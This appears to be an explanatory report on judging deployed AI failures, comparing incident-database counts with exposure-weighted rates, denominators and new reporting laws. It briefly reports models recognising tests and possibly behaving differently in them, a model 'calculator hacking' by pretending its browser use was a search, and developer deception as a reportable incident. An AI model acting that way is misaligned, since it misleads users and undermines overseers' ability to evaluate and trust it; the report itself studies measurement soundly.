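# Exposure-weighted metrics and incident counts for judging deployed AI safety failures

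## What there is to measure when a deployed AI system fails

A deployed AI system is one in working use by the public or inside an organisation, such as a chatbot, a driverless taxi, or an agent that writes and runs code with little supervision. Outsiders usually judge the failures of these systems by counting incidents, which are reported events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The alternative is to measure how often users encounter a failure, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how severe it is. These measures are called exposure-weighted because they adjust for how much people use the system and how many of them a failure affects. An incident count does neither, so a service with a billion users and a service with a thousand look equally safe if they have the same number of incidents.

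### Failures in use and failures in tests

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system goes into at least partial working operation. A deployed failure is a failure after that point. Developers also look for failures before it by running the model on prepared prompts, but the test scores are poor predictors of what users will encounter.

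OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's test of hard prompts with samples of real ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content 0.0% of the time on the test, but in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies in real traffic. The two models before it had also scored 0.0% on the test, while their rates in real traffic were 2.0 and 0.8 per 100,000, so the test missed a more than fivefold rise from one model to the next. For harassment, the test overstated the rate of failure in use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the test prompts but in only 63.4 of every 100,000 real replies, or about one in 1,600.

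Part of the gap arises because testers pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, which makes failures far more common than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that its test error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

Tests also typically use only hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). If a model fails once in 100,000 ordinary requests, a test of 1,000 such requests has about a 1% chance of catching a failure, but a service with a billion requests a day would produce about 10,000 failures daily.

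Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests and 5.38% of the real conversations. The same input can produce different outputs on different days, and no laboratory fully reproduces the settings in which models are deployed. Measuring how often a deployed system fails therefore requires observing it in use.

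### Violation, exposure, harm and report

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. The answer is a violation if the developer's rules forbid it, even if nobody complains. Every conversation on the service is an exposure, meaning an opportunity for harm, including those in which the chatbot answers properly. Harm is any injury that results, and there may be none, because the user may know better and ignore the advice. A report exists only if someone notices the injury, connects it to the chatbot and tells somebody who records it.

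Any of these can occur without the next, and sometimes without the one before. An answer can harm a user without breaking a rule, because the developer never wrote one for that case. A report can exist without an injury, since databases also accept near misses and allegations.

On a content platform such as Facebook, one post that breaks the rules can reach a million people in an afternoon, while another that nobody opens does no damage to readers. Facebook samples views to measure the prevalence of violations, which is the share of views that were of violating content. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the share of nitrogen dioxide in the air. In a private chat, a bad reply usually reaches one reader, so prevalence is the share of replies, or of conversations, that break the rules.

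People easily confuse exposures, which are situations where a failure would be dangerous, with violations, which are the failures themselves. OpenAI's best-known figures are easy to misread this way. The company estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, a news report in The Decoder, calculates that this is 1.2 million people out of roughly 800 million weekly users. The estimate counts exposures and does not measure how often ChatGPT answered those people badly.

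A rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as a conversation, a view or a mile. The choice of unit, or denominator, can change the answer a good deal, and a section below covers it. A total is the number of failures, or the amount of harm, over a period. Multiplying the failure rate by the amount of exposure in that period gives the total number of failures. For example, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper, gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the probability that a query fails.

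### Where the numbers come from

Incident databases collect reports, mostly from the news. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from volunteers, and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. In 2026 the first held 1,460 incidents and the second held 9,218. The OECD monitor also lists "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines hazards separately from incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world because they depend on media coverage.

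Companies such as Meta and Google publish periodic transparency reports about rule-breaking content on their services. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content at 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the equivalent figure for YouTube, called the violative view rate, which is the percentage of video views that fall on videos breaking the site's rules.

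AI laboratories have only recently begun to publish their own rates of misbehaviour. The fullest set so far, from Williams and colleagues, covers 20 kinds in ChatGPT. Another OpenAI model graded the sampled replies for violations.

### Two identities

A raw incident count mixes together how much people use a system, how often a use does harm, and how likely a harmful event is to end up on record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the point in words. As a product it reads:

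> recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate per exposure × reporting propensity

Reporting propensity is the chance that somebody notices a harmful event and records it. The incident identity is true by definition, and it shows how little a reader of the count knows. The count is public, but companies seldom publish exposure, and nobody can observe reporting propensity directly, since that would take a list of the harms that went unreported. If incidents double in a year, the system may have become twice as dangerous, but it may also have twice as many users, or newspapers may have started covering the subject.

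The identity holds only approximately for real databases, because one entry may not correspond to one event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed filing repeat failures of the same system as "variants" of an existing incident, arguing that language models can produce thousands of unreported incidents and editors could never process each one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, gives a malware campaign a single record however many people downloaded the malware. For such databases, reporting propensity also has to account for bundling, because a thousand harmful events that share an entry add only one to the count.

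Total harm needs a different equation:

> total harm = sum, over all failures, of (number of exposures to the failure × severity)

Exposure here means contact with the failure itself, such as views of a forbidden post, rather than all use of the service. In *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, Schultz (2018), then the company's vice president of analytics, gave Facebook's version of the measure as views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view. The formula does not include time, but views accumulate while a failure lasts. Schultz called a piece of hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes far worse than one seen 10 times in 30 minutes.

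Severity is hard to quantify. In the ChatGPT figures, GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking" in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, meaning that it used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. It gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000. An unweighted total would make calculator hacking nine-tenths of the problem even though it is less serious, so some weighting is unavoidable. Yet Schultz conceded that Facebook could not compare the impact of different harms numerically and could only put them in order of priority. The report returns later to how others have tried to set the weights.

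If each of a system's failures harms one person and all are equally severe, total harm is exposure times harm rate times severity, and the incident count is exposure times harm rate times reporting propensity. Only the last factor differs, so incident counts rank systems correctly by total harm when the chance of a report is proportional to severity. That is plausible for deaths and fatal crashes, but much less so for harm that builds up slowly or that victims keep to themselves.

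### Models A and B

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two companies each run a chatbot for a year. For simplicity, assume every violation harms one user and all the harms are equally bad.

| | Model A | Model B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 billion | 50 million | A has 40 times as many |
| Violations | 20,000 | 5,000 | A has 4 times as many |
| Violation rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | B's is 10 times as high |
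| Reported incidents | 30 | 6 | A has 5 times as many |
| Incidents per 1,000 violations | 1.5 | 1.2 | A's is 1.25 times as high |

A has five times as many incidents as B and four times as many total violations, but B's violation rate is ten times A's. A has 40 times the exposure, a tenth of the harm rate and 1.25 times the reporting propensity, so the incident identity gives 40 × 0.1 × 1.25 = 5, which is exactly the ratio of the incident counts. A newspaper reader sees only those counts, 30 for A and 6 for B, and would naturally conclude that A is the dangerous product.

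That conclusion is backwards for somebody deciding which chatbot to use. The rate measures the risk of a single use, and a conversation with B carries ten times the risk of one with A. If all of B's users moved to A and A's rate held, their 50 million conversations would produce 500 violations instead of 5,000. If B grew to A's size and its own rate held, it would produce 200,000.

A public health official who wants to know how much harm there is needs the total count, which is higher for A. The conversations that went well do not reduce the harm to A's 20,000 injured users. Severity could reverse this ranking, though. If B's violations were on average more than four times as bad as A's, B would do more total harm with a fortieth of the traffic.

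The incident count covers only failures the public has heard about. Incident reports are still useful, because each describes a particular case and may reveal a kind of failure that nobody was sampling for. But the count can measure safety or harm only if one knows the other factors in the identity.

Companies prefer to measure prevalence. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) recommends it to anyone who asks, "How safe is the platform?" Prevalence is the right measure of how safe a single view is. It also makes a very large platform look good, because 0.15% of views sounds negligible but means 1,500 views in every million.

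Failure counts and failure rates also move in opposite directions in real data. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of failures therefore rose by two-thirds, while the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve.

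The levels in that estimate are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad answers from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations, which OpenAI says do not represent ordinary traffic, and applied it to every chatbot on the market. The rise in the total is also uncertain. Exposure tripled, so the total rose only if the true rate fell by less than two-thirds, and OpenAI put the improvement from its late-2025 safeguards and model update at 65%, just under that threshold. But users had the older models for most of that year, so a rise is more likely.

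The sixfold jump in database entries is even weaker evidence. Only six of the twelve entries for 2025 concerned individual people. Three described safety tests, and three were composite stories, one of which was added because OpenAI published the share of its users who show signs of suicidal thinking.

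## Incident counts and what they can show

### How a news story becomes an entry

The self-harm entries for 2025 were so mixed because editors at the AI Incident Database decide what counts as an incident. Anyone can submit a published report of something an AI system did. Editors filter these reports, then either open a new incident or add the report to an existing one. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who run the database, describe its rules in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. An allegation is enough, so editors don't have to establish that the system caused the harm. The database includes Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as a near miss. Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone go on a separate list of "issues".

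The rules for accepting reports also change over time. *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that the database's staff use a growing set of rules because experts have never agreed on what counts as AI. A rise in the incident count from one year to the next may therefore come partly from editors accepting cases they would once have rejected.

Wei and Heim (2025) explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the OECD's monitor uses software to crawl the web for media reports of AI incidents and classify them. This is probably one reason the monitor holds six times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

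Duplicate reports can also distort counts. The AI Incident Database counts incidents and reports separately, so ten articles about one crash make one incident. On 13 October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The number of reports per incident varies greatly by subject, averaging 7.5 for self-driving cars and 3.8 for deepfakes. The ratio of self-driving car problems to deepfake problems would therefore be about twice as high in a count of articles as in a count of incidents. If a monitor starts from articles, its total depends on how well the software recognises that two stories describe the same event.

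These incident counts are running totals. The AI Incident Database had passed 750 incidents in 2024 and has been growing by several hundred a year. The figure for the latest year is provisional because entries arrive late. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days. The delay model that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of only about 17 days, so most reports arrive within weeks and a few arrive years later.

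Journalists also read the incident databases that draw on their reporting. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, The Guardian ran a headline that described deepfake fraud as happening on an industrial scale and ended with "study finds".

### One entry, one victim or thousands

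An incident count weights all entries equally, but the events behind them differ enormously in size. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for all of it. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that they could have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident, and they cannot say exactly when the incident began or ended.

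The database has many separate entries for crashes involving the same car models, often with no technical detail to tell one from another. It records disinformation both as single items and as whole campaigns. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own entry, and so does a Russian campaign across Latin America made up of many separate falsehoods. The difference often comes from journalists, who may cover one video in depth and group a hundred others into a story about a trend.

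The hardest cases are harms spread so thinly that no individual victim can see them, such as a recommendation system that amplifies misinformation to thousands of people. The editors index each of these as one incident. Counting entries therefore gives the number of stories that the editors thought distinct, and anyone who wants the number of victims has to read the stories.

### A test against compulsory records

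Self-driving cars in California are a rare case in which researchers can check an incident count against compulsory records. Every company testing them on public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and declare each year how many miles its cars drove autonomously. Abraham and colleagues used these records to test the AI Incident Database. The results were unflattering to the database, even though one of the researchers, Sean McGregor, had introduced it in 2021.

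The database recorded 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 73 of those 128 months. The comparison with the DMV covers 85 months by the paper's count, although the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. In that period the database never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions.

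The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall in step and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring this figure shows that one series accounts for 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months, the highest correlation was 0.199, at two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

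They also borrowed a method from public health, where agencies facing patchy data often classify an epidemic by phase instead of trying to measure it exactly. Their six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A rule assigned each month to a phase according to how high the incident level stood against its average and whether it was rising. The researchers applied the rule to each series separately, and the two agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

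> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from the database about which phase the collisions were in.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database. It had no entry in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The DMV series was never in that phase, because at least one collision occurred every month from January 2019, so the two series could not agree in those 46 months. They agreed in a third of the other 39. The database series also includes Teslas with a human driver supervising and some crashes outside California, neither of which belongs in the DMV's records. A count restricted to the same cars might have matched better. Still, the 46 empty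 months are a serious weakness, because anyone who took a month without entries for a month without crashes would have been wrong nearly every time.

An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in a series found three in the database and five in the DMV records. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other three DMV shifts, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, did not appear in the database.

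The researchers then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven, which they could do only for December 2020 to November 2024. The raw count was essentially flat over those four years, with a slope of −0.007 incidents per month. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 per million miles over the whole period. But the p-value was 0.274, which means that if the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, not worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents, but the data are too weak to support that conclusion. They are compatible with both a falling rate and a constant one, and nobody could distinguish the two from the database alone because it contains no mileage.

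#### What an expert can get from the same entries

The researchers' second question was whether somebody who knows the industry could do better than the algorithms with the same entries and no DMV data, so they tried it themselves. They excluded the Teslas and the few crashes outside California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so a change in the number of incidents mostly reflects a change in miles driven. They then read the reports for signs of new deployments.

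Three events stood out. In February 2016, a Waymo car collided with a bus, marking the risk's arrival in California. In June 2022, as Cruise was expanding to catch up with Waymo, a Cruise car was in a collision in San Francisco that injured several people. In October 2023, another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and Cruise left the market as a result. Abraham and colleagues matched two of these dates to the most important shifts in the DMV data. In the summary of their paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, they conclude that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss", and that their phases should structure expert judgment without replacing it.

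The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The people who read the entries had also analysed the DMV records and knew what had happened to Cruise, and no independent panel repeated the exercise. The match is also loose, since the 2022 and 2023 events fall six months and two months from the nearest DMV shifts. More seriously, readers who assume that cars do not become less safe cannot detect a decline in safety. The researchers accept this limit and say that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

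### When the count follows the search

Companies can also inflate a count by looking harder. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, and US law requires US companies to report to it any such material they become aware of. NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 for that year, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, a 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025.

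Most of the rise came from Amazon AI Services, which submitted more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports while scanning data for training AI models. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that these reports contained no actionable information about offenders or victims. The scanner compared digital fingerprints of files with those of known abuse images. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

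Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the public's misunderstanding of the figures to July 2025, when The New York Times wrote that 485,000 AI-related reports had been filed in six months, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. The reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for new AI-made images, old images in training data and text prompts. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim before Bloomberg reporters established in January 2026 what Amazon had been counting.

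Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse material. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said the company deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, "which yields a high percentage of false positives". The incident identity in the previous section has no term for false alarms because it assumes that every record corresponds to a real harm, and with automated detection that assumption can fail for huge numbers of records.

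The rest of the 2025 figure still points to a large increase. NCMEC's categories for these reports add up to about 330,000, five times the 2024 total. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024, and if that year's AI total included all of them, reports from everyone else rose about ninefold. The full-year breakdown is less reassuring than Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. More than 182,000 reports concern people who possessed such material, made it or tried to. But about 145,000 of those involve users putting an existing abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt, and only about 7,000 are clear cases of generating or possessing AI-made images. For another 133,000, NCMEC cannot tell how the person used AI.

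The same tick-box also misses cases. NCMEC's staff have identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated since 2023, but the companies that submitted files labelled only about 11,000 that way.

A new law can change an incident count as much as a new scanner can. Reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC rose 323% in 2025, after the 2024 REPORT Act required companies to report it. NCMEC attributes the increase to this requirement and thinks the reports are finally showing how common the crime has been.

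### What the law requires companies to report

Governments are starting to require reports of AI incidents. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to the national authority where they occurred. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. A provider can file an incomplete report and finish it later.

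The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is elsewhere in the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. In practice it seems to have little to apply to until December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's guidance on how to report, which the Act required by August 2025, was still a draft when Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, listed it after the omnibus.

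Article 55 requires companies that build the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act describes these models as posing "systemic risk" and presumes that they include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The omnibus did not change this reporting duty, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), the rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 and enforcement starts a year later.

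In the United States, the main reporting duties come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and covers injury or death caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

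New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development of frontier AI models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and all frontier developers will have to report incidents under it. The law largely copies California's language but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) adds that New York requires a report once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires one only if an incident definitely has. The same event could therefore be counted in New York but not in California.

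| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | Formally applies; main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Applies |
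| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both state laws apply their heaviest obligations, such as publishing a safety framework, only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* puts the maximum penalty in California at $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

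These laws will produce better records of rare disasters, but they will not give regulators the kind of data on chatbots that California's DMV collects on self-driving cars. The DMV requires reports of every collision, however minor, and also collects mileage. Under SB 53, a case in which a chatbot talked one user into a fatal overdose would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident. A New York report has to contain the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. That list does not include how many people used the system or how many the failure reached. Article 73 does not require usage figures either. Regulators will therefore receive incident counts without the usage figures needed to calculate rates, and the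 counts will be incomplete if fear of liability keeps companies from reporting.

Abraham and colleagues propose widening Article 73 to cover all types of incident and protecting companies that disclose near misses. This would increase the share of incidents that get reported, but someone would still have to publish exposure data to turn the counts into rates.

### The case for counting anyway

Unlike a rate, a single well-documented incident report proves that a failure is possible, whatever the developer's tests had suggested. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the incident barely changed the rate of collisions per million miles, since California had been recording as many as 22 collisions a month. The description of what the car did mattered far more than the addition of one collision to the count.

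An incident report can also preserve the chain of events. Researchers have classified 188 entries in the AI Incident Database by the system's purpose, its method and the likely technical cause of the failure, marking which causes are known and which are guesses. A prevalence figure includes none of these details. However, outsiders can learn more from some reports than others, and Wei and Heim note that the independent databases often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat. News stories rarely explain why a model failed, and developers keep their logs private.

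The US aviation regulator's database combines flight logs with expert investigations. The staff of the AI Incident Database give it part of the credit for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Investigators learned from individual cases, but showing that flying had become safer required a rate.

Researchers can count incidents without companies' cooperation, which helps when companies refuse to share data and is essential when there is no company to ask. For example, anonymous users run their own copies of free deepfake software, so there is no central log of use for researchers to sample. Most of the available evidence comes from press reports and victims' complaints.

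A count can also set a lower bound on harm. If 30 separate, verified incidents each injured somebody, at least 30 injuries occurred, however many went unreported. The bound holds only for verified cases. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material, which is a lower bound on the number of victims. The 1.5 million AI-related reports to NCMEC don't set a lower bound on harm, because they include Amazon's false positives.

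With two independent lists of incidents, a researcher can go further and estimate how many events both lists missed. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

> estimated total = (events on list 1 × events on list 2) / events on both lists

If one list has 100 events, another has 60 and 30 appear on both, the estimated total is 100 × 60 / 30 = 200. By that estimate, the first list caught half of all events, which is its reporting propensity. The formula assumes that being on one list makes an event no more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor don't meet this condition, because both depend on the news. Both lists will include famous cases and miss obscure ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Pairing either one with a list from hospitals, insurers or courts would work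 better.

Other industries have estimated how many incidents their reporting misses, but AI has nothing comparable yet. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, which found that 91% of collisions reached the regulator's reporting systems. Those reports came from more than ten systems, and air traffic staff alone contributed 7% of them.

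The strongest argument for reports is that they can reveal a kind of failure nobody was looking for. OpenAI's published rates for ChatGPT cover 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and somebody had to define each one before a grader could search for it. A user can report that something went wrong without having a category for it. Hospitals have found the same. Wei and Heim describe a study of one emergency department in which staff reported most of the newly discovered incidents, but patients, their families and risk managers helped to identify others. New York's law will let the public as well as developers report critical safety incidents. However, people will not report a harm that is spread too thinly for anyone to notice.

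## Exposure and the choice of denominator

California can express collisions as a rate because companies must report their mileage as well as their crashes. Hardly any other kind of AI system has a public measure of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls this gap the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Santoro, a professor of management, advises the research project that produced Abraham and colleagues' six phases.

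### The argument for dividing by exposure

Santoro notes that a rising incident count may reflect more failures, more reporting or more use. These explanations call for very different policies, so Santoro concludes that regulators need a denominator to turn the count into a rate.

The starting point is sound, but dividing by exposure deals only with the growth in deployment. Rearranging the incident identity shows why:

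> recorded incidents ÷ exposure = harm rate per exposure × reporting propensity

If newspaper coverage doubles the number of cases that reach a database, the number of recorded incidents per conversation doubles too, even though the chatbot is as safe as before. Miles are a useful denominator for California's self-driving cars because the law also requires companies to report every collision, so the probability that a collision is reported should be close to 1. With a voluntary database, even a perfect measure of use would not show whether a change in the rate came from the system or the reporting.

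The argument also assumes that one exposure is about as dangerous as another. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a year, 100,000 of them about self-harm, and answers 1,000 of those badly. It then gains 10 million conversations a year about recipes. The rate of bad answers falls from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 20,000, but nobody at risk is any safer, because the chatbot still answers 1 in 100 conversations about self-harm badly. A good denominator therefore includes only situations in which the harm could occur.

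Often nobody can count those situations. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and that more than 90% of employers with such software rely on it for first-cut decisions. But nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers do not have to disclose when they use it and vendors do not report volumes.

### What counts as one exposure

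Even with complete records, an analyst has to choose a unit of exposure. Santoro considers three for medicine. An inference is any output the model generates, whether or not anyone reads it. An assisted decision is one in which a clinician responds to the system's recommendation. A patient encounter is any visit or stay during which the system was running.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 stays, 30,000 assisted decisions, 2 million inferences and 30 injuries. Its injury rate is 3 per 1,000 stays, 1 per 1,000 decisions or 1.5 per 100,000 inferences, all of which are correct. If the hospital set the software to check every patient twice as often and still had 30 injuries, the rate per inference would halve.

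Santoro argues that each unit implies a different theory of responsibility, but does not spell the theories out. A rate per inference implies that an injury is a defect in the model, for which the developer is responsible. A rate per decision implies that the clinician shares responsibility, because they could have rejected the advice. A rate per encounter implies that the hospital is responsible for running the system at all. We can't use any of these rates to prove that the AI caused the injuries, because that would require a comparison with unassisted care.

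Other systems raise the same choice:

| System | Unit | Who is mainly responsible | What can shift the rate when the system is no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Message | Model developer | More harmless small talk |
| Chatbot | Conversation | Developer and product designer | Longer conversations |
| Chatbot | User-week | Company, including for how heavily people use the product | Heavier use |
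| Agent | Action | Model developer | Splitting the work into smaller steps |
| Agent | Task | Developer and whoever set the task and the permissions | Longer tasks |
| Agent | Hour of running | Whoever leaves the agent running | A faster agent |
| Medical AI | Inference | Model developer | More background checks |
| Medical AI | Assisted decision | Clinician and developer | More trivial recommendations |
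| Medical AI | Patient encounter | Hospital | Running the system where it plays no real part |
| Vehicle | Mile | Fleet operator | Moving from city streets to motorways |

A new model can look much better or barely better depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, compares its factual errors with GPT-5.4's in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but replies contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If a model makes 10 claims per reply and gets 5% of them wrong, about 40% of its replies contain an error. If its successor makes 13 claims per reply and gets 4% wrong, that share rises to about 41%.

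Agents have this problem on a larger scale because one task can involve hundreds of actions, such as editing a file or sending an email. If 1 action in 10,000 goes wrong, independently of the others, a task of 200 actions has a 2% chance of a failure and a task of 2,000 actions has an 18% chance. As tasks grew longer, a developer could truthfully report a constant failure rate per action while users saw far more of their tasks go wrong. For always-on agents such as OpenAI's Dots, whose work may not divide neatly into tasks, hours of operation may be the only practical denominator.

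A laboratory can avoid part of the denominator problem by giving two models the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models had the same tasks, Astra's rate of flags per task was also about half of Sol's. The difference in the rate per action could have been larger or smaller, depending on how many actions each model took.

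Outside California, even the number of miles driven may have to be estimated. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes of automated vehicles in US federal records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They had to piece together national mileage from a trade association's estimates and Waymo's announcements, and arrived at 57 million miles for 2024 and 187 million for 2025. The resulting rates were 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024 and about 5.4 in 2025. However, they had two figures for Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and used the average. Using only one of them would put the 2025 rate at either 4.4 or 7.5. The rate fell in both cases, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

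### From a rate per view to a risk per person

People look at so many posts and videos that a tiny rate per view can mean a large risk per person. Suppose 0.05% of views on a platform are of violating posts, and a user views 2,000 posts a week. Each view has a 99.95% chance of being harmless. If the views are independent, the chance that all 2,000 are harmless is 0.9995 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about 37%. The user's risk is the remainder:

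> chance of at least one exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000 ≈ 63%

Here p is the rate per view and n is the number of views. Over four weeks, the chance of seeing at least one violating post rises to 98%. A platform could therefore correctly say that 99.95% of views are harmless, and a critic could correctly reply that most users see a violating post every week.

Real exposures are not independent, because some users seek out violating posts and recommendation systems show people more of what they have already watched. Suppose all the violating views fall on 5% of users. Prevalence is still 0.05%, but violating views make up 1% of what those users see, or about 20 views each per week. The share of users exposed in a week falls from 63% to 5%. Whenever users differ in their risk, the formula overstates how many people are exposed and understates how much those people see.

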